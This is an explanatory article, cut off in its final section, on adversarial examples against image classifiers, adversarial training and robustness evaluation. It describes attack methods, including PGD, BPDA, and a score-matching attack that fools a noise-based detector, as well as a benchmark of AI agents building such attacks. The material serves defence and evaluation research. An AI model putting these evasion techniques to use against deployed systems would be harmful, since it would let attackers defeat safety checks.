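# Adversarial examples and why robust training does not guarantee the safety of deep networks

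## What is an adversarial example, and what would count as a safety guarantee?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer. In the best-known cases, altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice makes an image-recognition network mislabel it, often with high confidence. Researchers study adversarial examples because attackers could use them and because these inputs show a network's worst-case behavior, which ordinary test accuracy does not measure.

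### Classifiers, scores and gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For an image, x is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. A deep neural network passes this list through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions and outputs one score per label. The label with the highest score is the network's prediction. A last step turns the scores into percentages, which people usually treat as the network's confidence.

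To train the network, developers choose a loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score. They then compute the gradient of the loss, a list of slopes showing how much the loss would rise or fall for a tiny change in each weight, and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. With the weights held fixed, the same calculation can be done for the input pixels. This gradient shows which way a small change to each pixel would raise the loss, so an attacker who has it does not need to guess how to change the image.

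### The discovery

Earlier work on evading spam filters and malware detectors covered linear classifiers and a few similar models. Biggio, Corona and colleagues extended it to neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013, posted online in 2017). Each classifier they attacked labelled an input malicious if its score was positive and legitimate if its score was negative. Their attack starts from a malicious input and moves it step by step down the gradient of the score, bringing it back whenever it exceeds a maximum distance from the starting point. In a toy demonstration, they altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier labelled it "7", though it barely looked like a 7 to the eye.

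Their serious test used malware in PDF files. The detectors counted keywords in a file's structure. Deleting parts of a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attacker could only add keywords, and five to ten additions got almost any malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who could not see the detector did nearly as well by training an imitation of it on 100 sample files.

The neural networks in this experiment at first seemed much harder to evade. Their score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was too small to guide the attack, which stalled after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that drew the file towards known legitimate ones, the attack evaded the networks far more often, using inputs that the first version had failed to find.

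The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They took an image x that a network f classified correctly and a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l while every pixel stayed between 0 and 1. The smallest change is hard to compute exactly, so they approximated it with an optimisation routine. This succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, labelled one set of images correctly before they were altered and labelled all of them "ostrich" afterwards. The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image.

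Random noise reduced accuracy far less. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, left the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

The altered images also caused errors in networks they were not made for, which a quirk of one training run could not explain. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits against one network and enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1. A differently sized network trained on the same data misclassified 98% of them, and a network trained on entirely separate data misclassified 43%. Noise of the same size caused error rates under 3%.

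### Limits, threat models and local robustness

To say that a change is small, one has to measure it. Write δ for the change, so that the altered input is x′ = x + δ. Two measures, called norms, dominate the literature:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, …, |δₙ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²)

The perturbation limit, ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed. Under an ℓ∞ limit, no single number in the image may change by more than ε, but all of them may change at once. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, so the attacker may change many numbers slightly or one number a lot. A common ℓ∞ limit for images is 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. If every number in a CIFAR-10 image changes by exactly 8/255, the perturbation has size 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm and 1.74 in the ℓ2 norm.

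The choice of norm determines which changes to an image count as attacks. Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, describes a network that labelled a red traffic light in a dashboard photograph green, with 90% confidence, after a change to one pixel. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing a single value by 0.5 would exceed an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 by a factor of about 16, but its ℓ2 size would be 0.5, which is within a limit of 1.74.

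The limit is one part of a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits can alter the image until it shows something else. The attacker may want any error or only a particular one. A malware author, for example, gains nothing from having a harmless program flagged. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe answers. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible,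 and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that this has become the most common assumption because it permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement. The paper also counts the attacker's computing effort as part of the threat model.

Not everyone accepts the small-change condition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found no consistent definition in the literature and preferred a wider one, which covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The narrow definition has one large practical advantage, which is that its absence can be written as a formula. A classifier is locally robust at an input x if

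for every input x′ within ε of x (‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε), f(x′) = f(x).

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh et al., 2019) treats robustness as a specification like those engineers write for software or circuits. The network is the system being checked, the attacker is its environment, and an adversarial example is a counterexample to the specification.

The formula requires only a stable answer, so a network that mislabels x can be locally robust there and still be wrong throughout the neighbourhood. The formula also concerns a single x, so a network may satisfy it at every image in a test set and violate it at a new image.

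### Why noise is not an attack

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even the simplest classifier has the weakness if its input is long enough. Take a linear classifier with one score,

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂,

which answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that the attacker may change each input by up to 8/255. To push the score down, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one (leaving aside pixels already at full black or white). Each change moves the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 of them push the same way:

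3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down. Every input still moves by 8/255, so the change is exactly as large as before in both norms. This time most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017,

about 55 times less. With n inputs and weights of equal size m, the chosen signs move the score by εmn and random signs typically move it by about εm√n, so the gap widens as inputs get longer.

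Suppose an image of a cat has a score of 0.5. An attacker can change the answer to "dog" by changing each input by just over 4/255. A tester who moves each input up or down at random by the full 8/255 would need a shift nearly 29 standard deviations from the average to get the same result. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts the chance of that below one in 10¹⁷⁹ per attempt. The random changes would have to be about 0.9 per input, almost the whole range from black to white, for a shift of 0.5 to be ordinary.

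Random testing often misses even failures that are far less rare. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

An ordinary outlier is an input unlike anything in the training data, and a tester can find one without knowing anything about the network. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of pure noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and in 98.35% of cases the network gave one digit a probability above 50%. An adversarial example, by contrast, is very close to an ordinary input, and it is harmful because the change to that input matches the network's weights.

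For a deep network, the gradient of the loss J takes the place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a single step,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

the fast gradient sign method. For a two-label linear classifier this is the exact worst case under an ℓ∞ limit, and for a deep network it is a cheap approximation. With ε = 0.25 it made one of their MNIST networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. They concluded that deep networks fail because they behave too much like linear ones.

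That explanation has not held up in its original form. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign counterpart crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, typically more than lines in random directions do. But the effect of dimension does not depend on the network being linear along that line. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, assumed only that the boundary between two labels is nearly flat, and proved that noise in a random direction must be about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the label, where d is the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 that is the same factor of 55. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same square-root law for other kinds of noise on linear classifiers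 with random weights.

Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can search only within a random set of directions, one for every hundred input dimensions. Their theory predicts that this attacker needs changes ten times as large as the smallest an unrestricted attacker needs. In tests on four deep networks, two of them trained on ImageNet photographs, the measured average was within about 10% of the prediction. A change ten times as large as an imperceptible one may still be hard to see, so even an attacker this restricted does much better than chance.

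### Three claims about a robust network

People who call a network robust may mean that known attacks fail against it, that no adversarial example exists within the limit, or that the system built around it makes safe decisions. These claims need different evidence.

Experiments can show that known attacks fail. The tester runs a set of attacks on a set of test inputs and reports the share still classified correctly, called the accuracy under attack. Adding a better attack can lower this figure but never raise it, so the figure is an upper limit on the network's real robustness. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Kwiatkowska makes the same point about search methods in general, which can't guarantee that no adversarial examples exist just because they fail to find any.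 In an early example, flat regions in Biggio's networks caused a search to fail even though adversarial examples existed.

Local robustness means that no adversarial example exists within the limit. Because this is a claim about every permitted change, it needs a proof. For the linear classifier, the proof takes one line. The largest possible drop in the score is 0.96, so no permitted change can make the score negative for a cat image that starts at 1.2. If the image starts at 0.9, an adversarial example exists, and we can find it from the signs of the weights. For a deep network, finding the exact worst case usually takes too much computation, and formal verification is the attempt to prove robustness anyway. A successful proof covers only the chosen input, norm and ε.

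A system's safety depends on the consequences of its decisions, and local robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A network can have adversarial examples without causing harm. Kwiatkowska calls her traffic-light example somewhat artificial because a real controller would also use other sensors. Satisfying the robustness formula doesn't rule out failure either, because real attackers need not keep their changes within ε. Gilmer and colleagues describe people who stream pay-per-view boxing illegally and evade automatic detection by cropping the picture or re-filming a television screen, which are obvious changes that viewers don't mind. Dreossi and colleagues discuss a version of the problem in which an input counts as adversarial only if it leads the whole system to violate its specification.

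*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) lists three things a guarantee of safe decisions would need: a specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model that describes how the system's actions change its surroundings, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification relative to that model. The verifier may produce a proof covering all inputs or a reliable upper bound on the probability of a violation.

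Dalrymple and colleagues see some value in testing. If a car drives a million miles without intervention, its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one in a million miles. But that estimate may no longer apply if conditions change, for instance if people begin to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars. The guarantee in their own proposal is similarly limited because it holds only relative to the world model, and they admit that terms such as "harm" are hard to formalise. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) concludes that a world model's predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the system updates itself.

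## How does adversarial training work, and how much has it achieved?

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against adversarial examples. Developers alter inputs to fool the network and train it to label the altered inputs correctly. They generate new alterations throughout training because those that fooled an earlier version may no longer fool the current one.

Goodfellow and colleagues made this cheap enough to be practical, because their fast gradient sign method let them attack every training image each time it came up. Their training loss gave equal weight to the original image and the attacked one:

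½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)).

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. But the tests used the same one-step attack as the training, so the results are weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was also still 81.4%.

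### The min-max objective

The modern form of the method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small over the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss at each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation limit:

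minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The developer chooses the weights to solve the outer minimization, and the attacker, who knows all the weights, then solves the inner maximization by choosing a separate δ for each image.

With the usual loss, cross-entropy, an image is guaranteed to have no adversarial example within the limit if the exact inner maximum of the loss is below log 2, about 0.69. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label, so when it is below log 2, the correct label has more than half of the probability and must be the network's answer.

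For a large network, developers estimate the inner maximum by running an attack instead of computing it exactly. The δ that the attack finds may give a lower loss than the true maximum, so training can drive the measured loss towards zero while another δ still gives a higher loss. Even an exact maximum would cover only the training images.

Mądry and colleagues argued that the approximation is good in practice. They ran their attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. They conjectured that gradient-based attacks will not find points with a much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated ones could still exist.

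### One training step

The attack is called projected gradient descent (PGD). It increases the loss, which is the same as descending the negative of the loss. The settings below, a limit of ε = 8/255 and ten steps of size α = 2/255, are common for CIFAR-10 and are the ones used in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

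First, the program draws a random perturbation δ⁰ within the limit. It then repeats the following step for t = 1 to 10:

δᵗ = clip( δᵗ⁻¹ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δᵗ⁻¹, y)) ),

where the gradient is taken with respect to the input, and "clip" cuts every entry back to the range from −8/255 to 8/255. Suppose that one pixel value starts at −3/255 and that raising it always raises the loss. It moves to −1/255, then 1/255, 3/255, 5/255 and 7/255. The sixth step would take it to 9/255, so the program cuts it back to 8/255, where it stays. Ten steps can cover 20/255, and the permitted range is only 16/255 wide, so any value can cross from one end to the other. Unlike the one-step method, PGD recalculates the gradient after every move and can change direction if the loss surface bends.

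Last, the program updates the weights as in ordinary training, using the attacked image with the original label:

θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ, x + δ¹⁰, y),

where the gradient is now taken with respect to the weights and η is a small step size. In practice it does this for a batch of images at once. When the same image comes up again, the network has changed and the attack starts from a new random point.

This update may not lower the worst-case loss, since the worst δ may move when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, shows that the gradient at the worst δ is also a gradient of the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and δ is an exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, because common network layers have kinks and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the loss under attack still fell steadily during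 training.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports a CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step projected gradient descent (PGD), that classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Some networks trained against PGD were too small to learn anything useful and gave every image the same label.

Most of the extra computation in adversarial training comes from the attack, since every attack step needs its own gradient calculation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, say that training slows by a factor roughly equal to the number of attack steps. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration with ten steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

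### How one-step training collapses

Training with a single attack step takes less computation, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way at 8/255 had no resistance to PGD. Wong and colleagues reproduced the failure with a network whose accuracy was 85.18% on clean images and 0.00% under PGD. When they started the step from a random point and lengthened it to 10/255, accuracy under PGD rose to 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 brought it back to zero. Using the random start, the 10/255 step and other shortcuts, they trained a network to 45% accuracy under attack in six minutes on one graphics card. Mądry and colleagues' original code, which trains a different network, took about 83 hours on the same hardware.

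Wong and colleagues named the failure "catastrophic overfitting". Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked it during training in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. For about 22 passes through the training data, the one-step attack and PGD were almost equally effective against their network. Around the 23rd pass, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who measured only accuracy under the one-step attack would have seen a large improvement.

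The collapse occurs because the single step finds the worst δ only if the gradient is the same everywhere within the limit, which means that the loss surface is flat, like a tilted board. Training can lower the one-step loss by making the network robust, or by bending the surface so that the gradient at the original image points towards a harmless change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that gradients at nearby points stopped lining up at the moment of collapse.

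They also showed that the random start does not reliably prevent collapse and helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller on average. When they stopped both runs before any collapse, a step of 7/255 without randomness did about as well as the random start (45.35% accuracy under PGD, against 45.60%). The random start raised the largest perturbation limit at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero again. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that on CIFAR-10 the random start delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

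Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy was a penalty that keeps the gradients aligned. Later researchers have proposed many others, including step sizes that adapt during training, and *SORA* (2026) surveys several families of these remedies. The cause of the collapse is still unsettled. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) states that there is no systematic explanation and that fast methods are still susceptible.

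### TRADES and the balance with clean accuracy

Mądry and colleagues' objective uses only attacked images, so a developer cannot choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted change to alter its answer.

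Natural accuracy and robustness can conflict. In a simple example, inputs between 0 and 1 are divided into stripes whose true labels alternate, and each stripe is as wide as the perturbation limit, ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but every input is within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, and no attack can raise that error. The example proves that a conflict is possible, but it doesn't show that one occurs with photographs, because researchers normally choose ε so that the true label doesn't change within it.

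The training method that Zhang and colleagues built on this split is called TRADES. Its loss for one image is

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)).

Here f(x) is the network's full set of probabilities. The first term rewards the correct label on the original image. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the original and attacked images, whether or not the original answer was right. The attack must start slightly away from x, because at x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

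The weight 1/λ sets the balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. On a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, raising it from 0.1 to 5 reduced clean accuracy from 91.31% to 81.72% and raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 26.53% to 50.64%. A higher weight does not always improve accuracy under attack. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues raised the same weight from 2 to 6 on a newer network trained with far more data. Clean accuracy fell by about two points, and accuracy under attack fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%.

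### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It also records any stronger attack that lowers a network's score, since a fixed set of attacks can overestimate robustness. These are some of its figures for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from a copy made in April 2026:

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
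|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Zhang and colleagues (TRADES) | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Best entry of 2019 | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best entry of 2020 | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry of 2021 | 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Best entry of 2023 | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

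Much of the rise since 2019 came from additional training images, first real ones and later ones made by generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues used scaling laws to choose the size of their network and trained it with the TRADES loss on 300 million synthetic images. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

The top entry's network mislabels 632 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images before anyone attacks it. Attacks within the limit can make it mislabel another 1,997, more than one in five of the 9,368 it otherwise labels correctly. Every attack tried so far has failed on the remaining 7,371 images. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, the natural error is 6.32% and the measured boundary error is 19.97%.

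The April 2026 copy of the leaderboard lists nothing published after 2024 and omits a slightly better result from Wu and colleagues. They trained a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another, to 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. Of 10,000 test images, the network mislabels 424 without an attack, and AutoAttack makes it mislabel another 2,079. That second number is 82 higher than for the leaderboard's top entry, so the whole improvement under attack came from better clean accuracy.

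Tests on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories and much larger photographs than CIFAR-10, usually use half the perturbation limit, 4/255. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give figures for four strong networks on a sample of 1,000 images. The best, a transformer called Swin-L, classified 79.7% of clean images correctly and 62.3% under AutoAttack. ResNet-101, an older design, scored 71.0% on clean images and 42.2% under attack. These percentages can't be compared directly with those for CIFAR-10, because the smaller limit makes attacks harder while the larger number of categories makes classification harder.

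### What the training gains and what it costs

At least part of the resistance is real. Wong and colleagues checked it on networks small enough for them to calculate the worst case exactly. A PGD-trained MNIST network scored 97.66% under attack at a perturbation limit of 0.1, and the calculation confirmed 96.7%, so the attack had failed to find an existing adversarial example for fewer than one image in a hundred. At a limit of 0.3, the same network scored 89.90% under attack, but the exact calculation was too large to finish. They could not do the calculation for CIFAR-10 at all.

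For larger networks, the evidence is that adversarial training has held up while other defences failed. Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 that their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under attack, and its accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard is less than two points lower. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 on the same leaderboard keep less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

Adversarial training also makes networks easier to interpret. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the weights of their adversarially trained network were more localised and formed patterns that a person could understand. Input gradients, which usually look like noise in an ordinary network, tend to follow the outlines of the object in an adversarially trained one. When a change to an image alters a robust network's answer, people can often see the change too.

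Robust networks still classify some images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time. The average had to be near 50%, because only one of the two networks could match a person's choice, but one network could have done clearly better than the others, and none did. A fairer test used 17 robust networks that had not been used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

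Apart from the extra computation, the largest drawback of adversarial training is lower accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinary counterparts. The robust networks lowered this accuracy by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.52 points on ImageNet. Only two of the 184 beat their counterparts, both by less than half a point. About half of the counterparts had only a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one, but all the ImageNet counterparts had the same design.

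The best robust networks lose less accuracy on unaltered images than the average robust network. Even so, the top network on RobustBench makes 632 mistakes on the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, while the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison gets 99.5% right and makes about 50 mistakes.

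## Why is surviving every known attack not a guarantee?

Anyone can confirm an adversarial example by running the network on it once, but when an attack finds none, it may have missed one that exists. There are too many possible alterations to check them all. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by at most 8/255, in whole brightness levels, it has up to 17 possible settings, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of the image. AutoAttack, the standard test behind the leaderboard figures, takes about 7,000 steps on an image that survives the whole test.

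True robust accuracy is the share of images that the network labels correctly in every permitted version. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on it, because the attacks produce only some of those versions. Certified accuracy, the share of images for which a proof exists, is a lower limit:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who introduced the leaderboard in *RobustBench*, note that computing a network's robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for very shallow networks, so no known method does it efficiently in general. They chose to publish only upper limits because the lower limits that can be proved are often far too low for networks that weren't trained to make such proofs easier.

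Adversarial training has the same weakness because PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, point out that lowering this bound does not guarantee that the true maximum falls. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the attack's loss a surrogate for the real risk. Training can reduce the surrogate by removing adversarial examples or by making them harder for that attack to find. The collapse of one-step training is an extreme case of the second outcome, and using more steps makes it less likely but does not rule it out.

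### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients give an attacker no useful direction, even though adversarial examples exist. A defence called thermometer encoding causes this by replacing each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 changes the seventh digit to a one. The network's output therefore changes only in jumps as the pixel value rises. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD has no slope to follow.

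The designers of thermometer encoding knew this and built a special attack for the encoded inputs. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of that attack and reported 80% accuracy under it, at a limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reproduced the 80% and then attacked the same network another way. The new attack ran the real network forwards but replaced each step of the staircase with a ramp when calculating the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 47% the paper measured for Mądry and colleagues' network, which has no encoding. The network had learned to resist a weak attack, and adding the encoding had made adversarial training less effective.

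Athalye and colleagues call the ramp trick Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). It works on any component that has a smooth approximation, and the gradients need only be roughly right if the attack takes enough steps. Other defences use randomness to obscure the gradient. One resizes and pads each image at random before classifying it. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws and reduced accuracy to 0.0%. A third group of defences runs a long loop of calculations on each input, which makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can then approximate the loop or search over a different set of variables.

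Masking often shows up in a defence's own test results. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, and an attack with no perturbation limit should always succeed. The thermometer paper's results failed the first of these checks, since adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack cut it only to 80%.

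### What adaptive attacks found

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and reduced the seventh's accuracy to 55%. The claims of the other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

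Researchers responded by testing defences more carefully. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, most of them already tested in this way, and circumvented all thirteen. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result does not give a failure rate for all defences. But they did not drop any that proved hard to break, and they needed no new techniques. Many of the original tests had reused a successful attack on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

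One of the thirteen was a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the network's scores shift unusually. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at 8/255. PGD is easy to catch because it pushes the network towards abnormally high confidence in the wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues instead changed the input until its scores matched those of an unaltered image from another category. The detector then caught at most 17%. When they also required the scores to match after adding noise, the detector caught none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

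*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences it studied. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando et al., 2025) tested whether language models could build such attacks. AI agents were given a defence's paper and code and asked for working adversarial examples. The best agent on published code broke 21% of 51 implementations, and another broke 75% of 24 versions rewritten as teaching exercises. These results date from early 2025 and used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet; models have improved a great deal since. The same paper counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

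### AutoAttack

Expert attention is scarce, and even researchers who tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' 2019 testing guidelines sometimes overestimated their defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built a test that anyone can run without tuning. AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

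1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and it restarts from the best point so far.
2. The same method with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong labels in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer.
4. Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

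The second loss is there because cross-entropy can mask gradients by accident. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes no answer, but it can blind PGD in this way. Croce and Hein's alternative divides one gap between scores by another. For a correctly classified image with highest scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, it is

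−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

and multiplying every score by the same number leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant aimed at one wrong label at a time. On one CIFAR-10 network the first attack left 89.48% accuracy and the second left 0.00%.

Across 49 networks from published defences, AutoAttack found lower accuracy under attack than the original paper reported in every case but one, where the two figures were within 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points in 13 cases, and more than 30 in 8 of those. Using several kinds of attack also helped with networks that had no obvious gradient masking. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained against PGD, kept at least 90.57% accuracy under each of the three gradient-based attacks at a limit of 0.3, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 88.56%. This is a mild form of one of Athalye and colleagues' warning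 signs.

AutoAttack became the standard because it takes about as much computation as the tests researchers already ran, runs without the user choosing any settings, and gives results that can be compared across defences. RobustBench, which Bunzel describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness, adopted it. Researchers who work on proofs of robustness use it too. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports AutoAttack accuracy beside certified accuracy.

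Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and said that it was not the ultimate attack. RobustBench generally accepts only networks that have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues set these limits because they knew of no standard test that works reliably on other networks.

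### Two defences that AutoAttack overrated

k-Winners-Take-All replaces the usual nonlinear function in each layer with a rule that keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which values survive, and the scores jump. Its designers did this on purpose to defeat gradient-based attacks, and they reported 52.4% accuracy under attack for one CIFAR-10 network. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%. The gradient-based attacks did much of the work, but Square Attack then cut accuracy by more than 10 further points. FAB, run alone, did not find a single adversarial example.

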